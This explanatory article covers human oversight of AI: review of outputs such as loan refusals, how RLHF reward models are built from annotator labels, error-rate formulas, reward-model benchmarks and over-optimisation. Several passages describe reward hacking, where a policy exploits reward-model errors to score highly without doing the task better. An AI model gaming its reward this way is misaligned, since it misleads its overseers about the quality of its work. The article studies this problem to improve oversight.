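# Human-in-the-loop oversight of AI: checking reward models and correcting outputs

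## Where people check an AI system, and how a check is scored

Human-in-the-loop oversight means that people check an AI system and can change what it does. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as one or more people deliberately monitoring a system's operation and output, and intervening when professional judgement, established criteria or the law requires it. Correcting one output and retraining the system both count as interventions. Oversight is judged by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, so a person's presence alone is not enough.

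Banks often use a traffic-light system to sort loan applications, according to *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), a study from the Berlin research institute HIIG. A credit bureau scores the applicant, and the bank's own model turns the score into a colour. Green applications are approved, red ones are refused, and yellow ones go to a risk analyst, who reviews the applicant's finances and decides. One adviser told the institute that he would never have expected parents on parental leave to get a mortgage, until a caseworker told him to process their application by hand.

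Most of these systems still run on fixed if-then rules. A bank could go further and have a language model draft a loan refusal, with reasons, for a loan officer to sign. People could then act at two points. During training, months before the refusal is drafted, people can compare pairs of sample letters and mark the better one, and their judgements become the scores that train the model. Later, the officer can compare the draft with the applicant's file and change it. The officer's correction affects one applicant, whereas a mistake in the scores can affect every applicant whose letter the model drafts. Gaube and colleagues give an example of the same division of labour in hospitals, where a radiologist corrects the AI-written report on one patient, while a system designer watches for drift across many cases and eventually retrains the system.

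### What "human in the loop" has meant

"Human in the loop" can refer to a person's role in training an AI system or in overseeing it once it is in use, which causes a good deal of confusion. In *Crediting Humans*, Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025) found that computer scientists mostly use the phrase for a person who helps train a system, while regulators mostly use it for a person who intervenes in a system already in use.

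*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the current use of "human in the loop" to three sources. In aviation, the human is an operator who watches an automatic system and steps in to prevent harm. In the debate on autonomous weapons, the human is someone who must authorise a consequential action. In machine learning, the human is someone whose responses train the model.

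The earliest printed uses of "human in the loop" implied less control than any of these. In *Human Where?*, Anderson and Fort (2022) searched archives and found the first distinct mention in a 1958 US Naval Research Laboratory report, part of the literature on missile fire control. Engineers in that field treated the operator as a component. Two of them wrote in 1954 that the operator's task should ideally be "no more complex than that of a simple amplifier", and they wanted to replace the human with a machine part wherever they could. Watching the system for safety was a separate, secondary job. By 1993, machine-learning researchers were using the phrase for a human who trains an algorithm.

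Someone who uses an AI agent, a system that carries out many steps on its own, may fill all three modern roles at once by watching for harm, authorising actions and, if the developer trains on those approvals, providing training feedback. Mitchell and colleagues, who argue more broadly that agents wear down their overseers' skills, describe a possible loop, which they have not measured. If a tired user approves plans after a glance and the developer counts each approval as a success, training will favour confident summaries that are easy to skim. The two places of checking are therefore connected, because a careless check on an output can become a bad training signal.

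### Checking the scores that train the model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to put human judgement into training. Developers usually start from a model that has already learned from example answers. Four steps follow.

1. People compare answers. The model writes two answers to one prompt and a person marks the better one. The two answers and the label form a preference pair.
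2. Developers fit a reward model to these pairs. This is a second model that learns to predict which answer people would prefer, and it gives any answer a score.
3. Training pushes the policy, meaning the AI model itself seen as a rule that turns inputs into outputs, towards answers with high scores. A penalty usually keeps it close to its starting point.
4. People test the result, for example by comparing its answers with those of another model.

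The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the best-known early result of such a test, in which people preferred answers from InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained this way, to answers from much larger models without the training. According to the book, developers usually repeat the steps in production, revising the preference data, the test prompts and the reward model as they go.

Step 3 of training runs without waiting for human feedback. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, regard this as the key to making the method practical, because people can answer comparison questions at their own pace while the reward model scores every attempt. As a result, no person has read most of the answers the reward model scores. An annotator sees two answers and can change one label, which slightly alters the reward model and, through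 it, the policy, but the annotator sees neither change. Where the reward model is wrong, the policy can get a high score by exploiting the error instead of doing the task better, which researchers call reward hacking.

Developers can train a model without collecting new human labels. For *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, developers used an existing public reward model. They also used a public dataset of human preferences, but only for its prompts, so any human judgement that shaped this stage came from people labelling for another project. Other methods have no reward model to check. Direct preference optimization, as *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) points out, trains the policy directly on preference data, so developers who use it have no separate scoring function to inspect.

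### Checking an output before, during or after it takes effect

The other place to check an AI system is at its outputs or actions, which a human reviewer may accept, change or reject. What the reviewer can achieve depends on when the review happens.

When review comes before the action, the system cannot act until a person agrees. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), gives the example of an insulin pump, where the system proposes a dose and a doctor validates or adjusts it before the patient receives it. Under monitoring, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. When review comes after the action, a person examines what the system has done and reverses what was wrong.

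Sources use the usual labels for these arrangements inconsistently, so it is clearer to say in plain words when the review happens. AESIA calls review before each action "human in the loop" and review afterwards "human on the loop". According to Anderson and Fort, a European Commission expert group used "on the loop" in 2019 for monitoring a system and intervening in its design cycle. *Principles into Practice*, a guide to military AI, uses "after the loop" for feedback on a finished operation, and criticizes many users of such terms for never defining which loop they mean.

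Reviewing an AI system's output before it takes effect is generally safer than reviewing it afterwards. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS), rates oversight of the running system as potentially the most consequential kind, because a person can still intervene before an output takes effect. AESIA usually recommends review before the action for high-risk uses and is wary of later review because some harm is hard to undo. Unlike a loan refusal, an injected dose cannot be reversed. The agency also wants a mechanism that switches the system off immediately, regardless of when review takes place.

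Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, warn against treating an available takeover button as evidence of effective control. In 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators found that the safety driver, who was supposed to be supervising the car, had been watching a television show on her phone. A person's signature on a decision may also prove little. In a ruling on the German credit bureau Schufa, which Züger and colleagues discuss, the European Court of Justice held that a decision can still count as automated if the human who makes it "draws strongly" on the system's output.

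### Catch rate and false alarm rate

Two rates measure how well a reviewer tells correct outputs from wrong ones. The catch rate is the share of the wrong outputs they review that they mark as wrong. The false alarm rate is the share of the correct outputs they review that they mark as wrong.

The share of errors a reviewer catches and the share of correct outputs they wrongly reject have to be read together. A reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error, as *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) observes, but would also reject every correct output. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) borrows two concepts from signal detection theory to separate a reviewer's ability from their tendency to report errors. Sensitivity is how well a person can distinguish errors from correct outputs. Response bias is how readily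 the person reports an error, given the same evidence.

The model in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* makes the difference concrete. It treats the evidence about an output as a noisy measurement, and gives the catch rate as

d = 1 − Φ(z − m√I)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, m is the size of the error, I is the precision of the evidence, and z is a threshold set by the false alarm rate the organisation accepts. Precision grows with the reviewer's skill, the number of inspection steps and the help of automatic checkers. For a reviewer with a false alarm rate of 5% and a catch rate of 50%, doubling the precision of the evidence lifts the catch rate to about 75%. The reviewer could also reach 75% on the old evidence by becoming more suspicious, but the false alarm rate would rise to about 17%.

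### The errors that remain after review

What matters to the applicant or the patient is how many errors survive the whole process, including any that the reviewer adds. The remaining error rate is

**e(1 − s·d·k) + (1 − e)·t·a**

The first part counts the AI's errors that get past review. The second counts correct outputs that review has spoiled.

| Term | Meaning | What moves it |
|---|---|---|
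| e | The AI's error rate before review | Preference data, checks on the reward model, rubrics (written scoring criteria), training on past corrections |
| s | Share of wrong outputs that a person reviews | Routing, meaning the choice of which outputs go to a person; approval prompts, which halt an agent until a person agrees |
| t | Share of correct outputs that a person reviews | Routing and approval prompts |
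| d | Catch rate | Time, skill, fatigue, the evidence on the screen, the habit of trusting the machine |
| k | Chance that the reviewer repairs a caught error | Authority to override, editing tools, knowledge of the right answer |
| a | Chance that the reviewer makes a correct output wrong | False alarms, followed by bad corrections |

Suppose the bank's model gets 5% of its draft decisions wrong and an officer reads all of them, so s and t are both 1. The officer catches half of the errors (d = 0.5), repairs 80% of those (k = 0.8) and spoils 2% of the correct drafts (a = 0.02). Out of 1,000 drafts, 50 are wrong. The officer catches 25 and repairs 20, which leaves 30 wrong. The officer also spoils 19 of the 950 correct drafts. The total is 49 wrong decisions, or 4.9%, which is one fewer than without the officer's review.

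The rate a is small, but it applies to nineteen times as many drafts as the catch rate does, and it matters more as the AI improves. With the same officer, review adds more errors than it removes once the AI's own error rate drops below about 4.8%. If the AI erred in 2.5% of cases, review would raise the error rate to about 3.5%. This count treats all errors as equal, but a bank might gladly accept 19 clumsy edits in exchange for 20 fewer unjust refusals.

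Planners often leave these losses out. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) assumes, as a deliberate simplification, that reviewers are always right. Under that assumption, d and k equal 1, a equals 0, and the remaining error rate in the formula falls to e(1 − s), because every error that reaches a person is corrected.

People who catch an AI's error don't always correct it. *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI judge for teaching videos, had experts check AI ratings that included planted errors. The experts caught 44% of these, with a 10% false alarm rate, but revised their own ratings in only 21% of the cases with a planted error, against 17% of the cases where the AI was right. Sometimes employers discourage or prevent corrections. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers. Advisers could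 formally override it, but the EDPS describes heavy workloads, unclear guidelines and local managers who discouraged or even prohibited overrides, and k is zero when an adviser spots a mistake but isn't allowed to change it.

Because s, d and k are multiplied together, the same proportional drop in any one of them has the same effect on the result. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) illustrates this with a simulation of checks on US food benefits, in which software flags 80% of the detectable errors and a person corrects 80% of the real errors among the flags. When reviewers look only at flagged cases, 17 jurisdictions reach the target if either figure is lowered to 60%, and 21 reach it if either is raised to 100%.

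Routing changes s and t. Suppose the bank finds a warning signal that sends the officer 80% of the wrong drafts and only 20% of the correct ones. The officer now reads 230 drafts out of 1,000, and the remaining error rate falls to 3.8%. This is lower than when the officer reads every draft, mainly because the officer has fewer correct drafts to spoil. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives the error rate among unread drafts as e(1 − s)/(1 − b), where b is the share of all outputs under review. Here that is 1.3%. For a given e and b, either s or this error rate determines the other, so reporting both adds no information.

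The terms also affect one another, so improving one can worsen another. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition* (2026) tested people on false matches, where software wrongly pairs photographs of two different people. Human review cut these errors under a range of settings. But stricter settings, which reduce the software's own errors, also made the remaining errors harder for people to spot, presumably because only close lookalikes were left. At the strictest setting, which lets through about one false match in 100,000 comparisons of different people, the reviewers' catch rate was less than half their rate at looser settings. If the bank's model halved its error rate to 2.5% and the officer's catch rate also halved, full review would raise the error rate back to about 4%.

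## Building a reward model from human judgements and checking it before use

Annotators need instructions on which qualities to put first before they can compare the bank's sample refusal letters, because one letter may be warm but vague about the reason for the refusal, while the other is blunt and accurate. OpenAI asked its InstructGPT annotators to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and its researchers used a shared chat room to answer questions about difficult cases.

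### From labels to scores

Each preference pair has a chosen letter and a rejected one, and the reward model gives each letter a single number, r. The usual link between these numbers and people's choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. The probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

**P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + e^−(rA − rB))**

Two letters with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring letter a 73% chance, a gap of 2 gives it 88%, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Only the gap matters, so scores of 4 and 3 lead to the same prediction as scores of −10 and −11, and a score of 4 can't be interpreted on its own.

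To fit the model, developers minimise a loss averaged over all the pairs. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, give its standard form, which for one pair is

**loss = ln(1 + e^−(r_chosen − r_rejected))**

The loss is 0.69 when the two letters score the same. It falls to 0.31 when the chosen letter is ahead by 1 and rises to 1.31 when it is behind by 1. A pair changes the scores more when the model's prediction was more wrong. The gradient with respect to the score difference has size 0.27 when the chosen letter is ahead by 1, and 0.73 when it is behind by 1. Labels that contradict the model therefore change it most, which helps if the annotator was right but does damage if the annotator clicked the wrong letter.

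The gap between two letters' scores reflects how predictable annotators' choices are, not how much better one letter is. If 73 of 100 annotators prefer letter A, the best-fitting gap is about 1, whether A is slightly better or far better. Random mistakes shrink the gap. If annotators mark the wrong letter a fifth of the time, even an obvious winner gets only 80% of the votes, so the best-fitting gap is at most about 1.4.

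### What an annotator's label stands for

The bank has to decide what makes a label correct before anyone can check the labels. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* distinguishes three accounts of the annotators' role. Under *extension*, annotators apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to read. Under *evidence*, they supply information about something independent of the designers' views, such as a fact or the opinion of a community. Under *authority*, they have some right to decide how the system behaves because they represent the public, much as a jury has the right to decide a verdict.

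| What the label stands for | Whom to recruit | A question that fits | What validation means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension of the designers' judgement | People who judge as the designers would | Which letter best fits company policy? | A match with labels the designers wrote; agreement between annotators |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this statement true? | Agreement between annotators, as a sign that they are tracking the same fact |
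| Evidence about opinion | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | A sound sample; disagreement is part of the finding |
| Authority | A random, representative group | Should the system be able to write this? | A fair selection and a fair way of combining votes |

The refusal letter raises all of these questions. The bank decides whether the letter follows its style guide. Someone who understands credit files can check whether it gives the true reason for the refusal, since that is a matter of fact. Applicants may disagree about whether it is insulting, since that is a matter of opinion. The paper recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions like these and collecting labels for each in the way that suits it.

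OpenAI used 75% agreement with its own researchers as a soft cut-off for InstructGPT annotators, which fits extension. When Anthropic collected preference data in 2022, it did not filter crowdworkers by agreement and mostly let them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. The paper classes Anthropic's approach as evidence.

The accounts also differ on how to treat a split vote. Suppose six of ten annotators prefer letter A. If the question is factual, the bank can reasonably record A as the winner and treat the other four votes as noise. But if the question is what applicants think, the answer is 60%, and recording only a win for A loses most of that information.

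Some accounts of the annotators' role contradict each other. A bank that dismisses annotators for disagreeing with its compliance department cannot present their labels as its customers' views. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* warns that such a claim can appear to shift responsibility for harm away from the designers, even though they kept control. A more common problem is that the instructions don't say whose standards to apply. If annotators are told only to pick the more harmless answer, one may apply company policy, another their own conscience and a third their guess at public opinion. The paper suggests that this may partly explain why annotators often disagree.

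### Agreement between annotators, and who settles a dispute

The simplest check on labels is to give the same pair of letters to several people and see how often they agree. Raw agreement overstates how reliable the labels are, since two people who choose at random between two letters agree half the time. Statistics such as Cohen's κ correct for this by computing (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement). Two annotators who agree on 80% of pairs, and each pick the first letter half the time, have a κ of 0.6.

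Developers often respond to disagreement by deleting the disputed items. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, had three annotators judge each of 350 pieces of creative-writing data and kept the 207 on which they agreed. Three people who each picked the better text 84% of the time would agree on about that share, if they erred independently and disagreed only about which text was better. The remaining items are cleaner, but probably also easier. A reward model tested only on them will look more accurate than it is on the contested comparisons, where developers most needed human judgement.

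Raters can also agree because they all make the same mistake. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) examined HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people grade answers from 0 to 4. They paired top-graded answers that their method marked as suspicious with similar answers that had low grades. An AI arbitrator confirmed a contradiction in 18 of 70 such pairs, against 4 of 70 in a comparison group. The faults in top-graded answers included invented citations and wrong calendar dates. Song and colleagues suspect that raters favour fluent, well-formatted text. If raters share this preference, they may agree on a grade that is too high.

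When annotators disagree, a developer can bring in an adjudicator, and the right one depends on the role the labels are meant to play. If the labels extend the designers' judgement, the designers can overrule the annotators. A credit specialist can settle whether a letter refusing credit states the true reason, but has no special standing to decide what applicants find insulting. If the annotators' group has the authority to decide, overruling it would defeat the purpose of asking. Experts can also write a rubric in advance instead of settling disputes one at a time.

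Giving annotators better information can partly replace an adjudicator. An annotator who looks up a date, for example, can reject a fluent answer that gets it wrong. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of having people check preference pairs, and measured the resulting reward model's average benchmark score, which started at 71.0. The score rose to 71.4 when annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, and to 72.1 when they also saw the type of task, the qualities a good answer should have and guidance written for that pair. It reached 74.2 under the full protocol, which also required annotators to look up facts with a search engine and use a language model to run code. The three groups of pairs were different, and reward models trained on them beforehand had varied by up to 0.6 points, so the first gain could be chance, but the last is much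 too large for that.

### Accuracy on held-out human labels

Developers test a trained reward model on pairs of answers held out of training. Its accuracy is the share of pairs in which it gives the higher score to the answer that people preferred. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) built a large test of this kind from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models. The test contains 16,038 labelled pairs from 6,120 people, and its accuracy measure excludes ties. Using many voters keeps any one person's taste from dominating, but it does not remove mistakes from the labels.

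Label errors lower the measured accuracy of a good model. If a is the model's true accuracy and q is the share of wrong labels, and the two kinds of error are unrelated, then

**measured accuracy = a(1 − q) + (1 − a)q**

With 20% of the labels flipped, a model that is 90% accurate has a measured accuracy of 74%, because it agrees with the label in 72% of cases where both are right and 2% where both are wrong. A perfect model would score 80%, and a model that is 80% accurate would score 68%. The 10-point difference between the 90% and 80% models therefore shrinks to 6 points, and the developer needs several times as many test pairs to detect it reliably.

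The formula does not hold if the reward model and the annotators make the same mistakes, such as favouring long letters. This may well happen, because the model learned from such annotators. The 90% model's measured accuracy is 90% if all its errors fall on pairs that the annotators also got wrong, but 70% if they all fall on correctly labelled pairs. The test therefore favours a reward model that has learned the annotators' bias.

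Song and colleagues looked for wrong labels in the widely used test set of HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic's 2022 work on helpfulness and harmlessness. The dataset has 160,800 training pairs and 8,552 test pairs. For each pair, the method finds the 15 pairs with the most similar prompts. It then measures the probability a language model assigns to the recorded label, first with no example and then with each similar pair as an example. An extreme change in this probability suggests that the label conflicts with those of its neighbours. The method flagged 450 test pairs. An AI arbitrator, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, then compared each flagged pair with the neighbour that contradicted it most.

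Gemini confirmed 191 label errors. Song and colleagues repeated the exercise with models from Meta and Anthropic. At least two of the three arbitrators agreed on 118 errors, and all three on only 38. The models differed mainly in their threshold for marking a label wrong.

The arbitrators looked at only a small part of the test set, chosen to contain mistakes, so none of these counts is an error rate for the whole set. A comparison group of randomly chosen pairs gives a better idea of how common label errors are. Gemini marked the label as wrong in 18.4% of these pairs, against 31.5% of the flagged pairs. The 18.4% is close to the 20% in the worked example, although a stricter arbitrator would have produced a lower figure.

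This audit used AI systems to check human labels and collected no new human judgements to settle disagreements. Other language models disagreed with the human label on about 37% of the whole test set, but on 73% to 83% of the errors Gemini had confirmed. Song and colleagues acknowledge that this agreement with the arbitrators may partly reflect tendencies that language models share. What counts as an error also depends on what the labels are taken to represent. In the training set, some labels put a harmful instruction above a safe refusal, and few people would defend them. But Anthropic let its annotators use their own idea of "helpful", so opposite labels on two similar pairs may simply reflect a disagreement between two people.

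The best evidence that the audit found real mistakes comes from retraining. Song and colleagues applied the same method to the training pairs, where Gemini confirmed 3,873 flawed labels. They reversed or deleted these labels and trained a model from scratch. Accuracy on the original, uncorrected human test labels rose from 68.45% to 68.96%. The gain is small and comes from one training run per version of the data.

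### RewardBench 2

Benchmark designers can avoid some of this noise by choosing questions that have a right answer. RewardBench 2, which Malik and colleagues built at the Allen Institute for AI, has 1,865 prompts. About 70% come from real conversations that earlier benchmarks had not used. In most of its six domains, the reward model scores four answers to each prompt, only one of which is right, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

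The domains establish the right answer in different ways. For factuality, two language models judge each answer separately, and the benchmark includes only answers on which they agree. For precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u", a program checks whether the answer obeys. For mathematics, the designers took a majority vote over many answers and then checked every item by hand. They also checked every safety item by hand. Another domain tests whether the model can distinguish answers that address the question from off-topic ones.

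The sixth domain, Ties, uses the score gaps from the Bradley–Terry model. A policy asked to name a colour of the rainbow could correctly answer "red" or "green". A good reward model should score every correct colour above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the gaps among the right answers. Otherwise training would push the policy towards one particular correct colour almost as strongly as towards correct answers in general.

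Reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on its predecessor, RewardBench. A good part of that drop could come from the format, because RewardBench compares answers in pairs, while RewardBench 2 tests whether a model ranks a right answer above three wrong ones. A model that ranks the right answer above each wrong one 90% of the time, independently, will rank it above all three only 73% of the time. Harder material also lowers scores. In the 2025 results, the best model averaged 84% overall but scored only 66% on precise instructions.

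Malik and colleagues then tested whether a reward model's benchmark score predicts how useful the model is in practice. The easier test was best-of-N sampling, in which a policy writes several answers and the reward model picks one. Across 113 reward models choosing from sets of 16 answers, the benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers.

Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The reward models with the lowest benchmark scores produced poor policies, so the benchmark was useful for ruling them out. But among reward models that suited the policy, those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good results. Some top-scoring reward models often failed to improve the policy at all because they were built from a different base model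 from the policy. The researchers advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own policy instead of downloading the model itself.

### Why similar accuracy can give different policies

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested the link between reward model accuracy and policy quality under tighter control. They trained ten reward models from the same starting point, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Each model in turn stood in for true human judgement while the other nine served as imperfect copies, which gave 90 combinations. More accurate copies tended to produce better policies, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-N sampling and 0.61 for PPO. But copies with nearly the same accuracy could still produce policies of very different quality.

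Accuracy measures only whether a reward model puts two scores in the right order. Suppose two reward models rank every pair of refusal letters identically, but one separates good letters from bad by 3 points and the other by 0.01. They have the same accuracy, but the second provides almost no training signal. Accuracy also gives every test pair the same weight, even though the policy may produce one kind of letter thousands of times.

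The choice of test pairs also matters. During training, the reward model scores the policy's own answers to the training prompts. If these look unlike the benchmark's, the reward model's accuracy on the benchmark may be misleading, as *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out. In experiments across several language models, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found that accuracy on RewardBench 2 correlated negatively with how well a reward model trained those models. Accuracy on prompts closer to the training prompts was a much better guide. Frick and colleagues had also reported a negative correlation for the top models on the first RewardBench. Wen and colleagues, however, found less benefit in taking test answers from the policy itself than in collecting several answers to each prompt, even with the same annotation budget.

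A more accurate AI judge can train a worse policy, as an October 2026 experiment on creative writing shows. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) compared two types of judge as the source of preferences during training. One type wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and the other gave only the verdict. The reasoning judges were more accurate at all five sizes tested, but the verdict-only judges trained the better policy in seven of eight matched settings. Similarly, a version of one reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a stronger policy than a later version with 82.3%.

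One weakness of the experiment is that no person read the stories. A third AI judge, trained on Reddit votes, decided which policy was better. It too gave verdicts without reasoning, so it may have favoured policies trained by similar judges. When Raychev and colleagues showed pairs of stories to another AI judge, it preferred the story from the policy trained by a verdict-only judge in 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance. In one of the winning settings, 94% of the stories opened with the same line, a fault that a human reader would have noticed.

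A developer can still use accuracy to throw out bad reward models. To choose among the good ones, the bank would do better to collect new labels on letters its own policy wrote, then train a trial policy and have people read what it produces. Even a reward model that passes can fail later, because training changes the letters it has to score.

### The right verdict for the wrong reason

A reward model can pick the better answer because that answer is longer or has neater headings. Such a model will pass a test in which the better answers happen to be longer. An ordinary reward model gives only a score, so a developer has to detect this reliance on style indirectly, by changing the style of the answers and seeing how the scores change.

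RM-Bench, a 2024 benchmark, tests whether styling sways a reward model's judgement. The styling favours the correct answer in its easy setting and the wrong answer in its hard setting. Liu and colleagues report that an earlier Skywork reward model was right 89% of the time on the easy setting and 42% of the time on the hard one, which is worse than chance. The best of the models they trained on 26 million pairs scored 97% and 87%.

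Generative reward models write out reasons before a verdict, which allows a more direct check. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* compares an AI judge's reasons with those of human experts. A language model first splits each expert's explanation into separate points. The judge then lists its five most important reasons, and a second AI model matches these to the expert's points, using each reason at most once. The score is the average share of the expert's points that the judge found.

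In one example, a user asks for advertisements for a game called Tips, with a 100-character limit, that include the idea of playing in advance. The human expert preferred the second answer because the first left out the name, ran over the limit and used hashtags, but noted that the second left out the idea of playing in advance. The OpenAI models o3 and o3-mini both chose the second answer, but o3 identified three of the expert's four points and o3-mini identified none. Instead, o3-mini cited the emoji and the clear labels, and gave the second answer credit for stating that it was under 100 characters, without counting them.

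Across the whole test, o3 and o3-mini had similar accuracy, but o3-mini's score for reasons was almost 50% lower. The best of the 19 models found only about 40% of the experts' points. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in other models. When the verdict was correct, the critique was still flawed 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 34% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On mathematics problems, correct answers almost never came with bad reasoning. A judge choosing between two answers can be right half the time by luck, which is hardly possible with an open-ended mathematics problem.

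Training a judge on verdicts alone can make its reasons worse. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, such training lowered the share of experts' points that one model found from 25% to 21%. The share of its reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. When the researchers rewarded the judge only for a correct verdict backed by matching reasons, it found 37% of the points. A policy trained with this judge scored 69% on a creative-writing benchmark, compared with 62% for a policy trained with the verdict-only version.

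The two papers present these results as evidence that judges often reach correct verdicts without sound reasons. That is probably right, but comparing a judge's reasons with an expert's is an imperfect test. A judge may spot a real fault that the expert did not mention and get no credit. A model's written reasons may also have little to do with how it reached the verdict, so a judge could learn to recite the expert's points while still basing its verdicts on word count.

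Human explanations are hard to replace in this check. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* tested ways of telling good critiques from bad on 49 examples that the researchers had labelled themselves. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 73% of the time when it judged a critique directly, and 92% of the time when it compared the critique with the main points of a human one. This is a reason for the bank to ask annotators for a sentence or two of explanation with each choice. Writing explanations takes longer, but the bank can use them to check the reward model's reasons as well as its verdicts.

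### Extending human labels with AI

Careful human labels are too expensive to collect by the million, so Liu and colleagues combined a limited number of them with many more AI labels to train Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of eight open reward models. They started from 40 million preference pairs, mostly from public datasets, and worked in two stages.

The first stage covered about a million pairs and ran for eight rounds. Human annotators, following the protocol with search engines and code checks, produced "gold" labels. Language models produced "silver" labels. In each round:

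1. The team trained a reward model on the silver labels and tested it on the gold ones.
2. Software searched the unchecked pairs for ones similar to those on which the reward model had failed or been unsure. It fetched up to eight for each failure, and fewer where the model had been right and confident.
3. Several language models labelled the new pairs. Each prompt included similar pairs with their human labels as examples, and the pipeline combined the models' votes.

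The team thus used human labels to test reward models, choose where to look next and guide the AI labellers. The second stage used no new human labels. If the best first-stage reward model agreed with a pair's existing label, however narrowly, the pipeline could keep the pair without further checking. If it disagreed, language models decided. The team also trained a separate reward model on only the human-verified labels and used it as a filter. The final training set had 26 million pairs.

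Liu and colleagues measured what the human work added by repeating the first round with parts removed. Filtering the data with language models alone improved the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could be chance. Filtering by people improved it by 2.3 points over the starting model. Showing the language models similar human-labelled examples added 0.9 points compared with using them without such examples. In an early version of the project, adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve on the starting model, whereas training on 290,000 pairs from the checked mixture was enough to beat the best earlier open reward model, which was almost nine times as large.

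The AI labellers in that comparison date from 2025 or earlier, and Liu and colleagues could not afford to use the strongest reasoning models of the time at full scale. The 0.1-point result may therefore understate what current models could do alone.

The pipeline can also miss labelling errors in its second stage, because human annotators see none of the pairs there. If a public dataset wrongly prefers the longer of two answers and the reward model shares that preference, the wrong label can enter the training set. In the first stage, annotators followed criteria written in advance for each pair. Liu and colleagues say that this made the labels more consistent but may have missed minority preferences. The method therefore suits questions of fact and company policy better than questions about what the public wants.

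## Human checks on the reward model while it trains an AI model

Training against the bank's reward model makes the policy more likely to write high-scoring letters, including ones the reward model scores highly by mistake. Such letters can therefore become common in the policy's output even if they were too rare to appear in a test.

Suppose one draft in 1,000 ends with a warm but empty promise to reconsider, and the reward model mistakenly gives these drafts its highest score. A test on 500 letters would probably include none of them. If the bank sends each applicant a single draft, 0.1% of applicants receive the promise. If the policy writes 16 drafts and the bank sends the one with the highest score, 1.6% do, and with 1,000 drafts, 63% do. The reward model's accuracy is the same in all three cases. Reinforcement learning has much the same effect, but it changes which drafts the policy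 tends to write instead of choosing among them.

### Over-optimisation

Over-optimisation means training against a reward model for so long that its score keeps rising while the quality it should measure stalls or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on most of these pairs. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model. The gold score rose at first and later fell, even though the smaller model's score was still rising.

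To measure how far a policy had moved from its starting point, the team used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is zero when two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities separate. If d is the square root of the divergence, the gain in the gold score was roughly

**d(α − βd)** for best-of-N sampling, and

**d(α − β ln d)** for reinforcement learning.

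α sets how fast quality improves early on, and β sets how fast the reward model's errors reduce the gain. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score under best-of-N sampling peaks at d = 2.5, 1.25 above where it started, and falls back to its starting value at d = 5. The team chose the best-of-N formula using sets of up to 1,000 answers, and it still held for sets of up to 60,000.

Random noise in the reward model can't explain the fall in quality. If noise made up a fifth of the variation in scores, a 10-point rise in the score would still mean a real improvement of about 8 points, and more training would still help. Quality falls only if the errors are worse than random noise, for example if the reward model badly overrates some unusual kind of answer.

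In these experiments, the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model had the same effect as stopping early. The policy moved less far, but its gold score at any given distance was no higher than without the penalty. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings. Larger reward models and more labels raised the gold score.

More labels help only slowly, however. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on the achievable gain, which grows roughly with

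**√min(ln M, K)**

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. When labels are the limiting factor, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the achievable gain by only about 41%. A developer with ten times as many labels can let K grow by about 2.3, and anything beyond that risks over-optimisation. The formula fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons closely.

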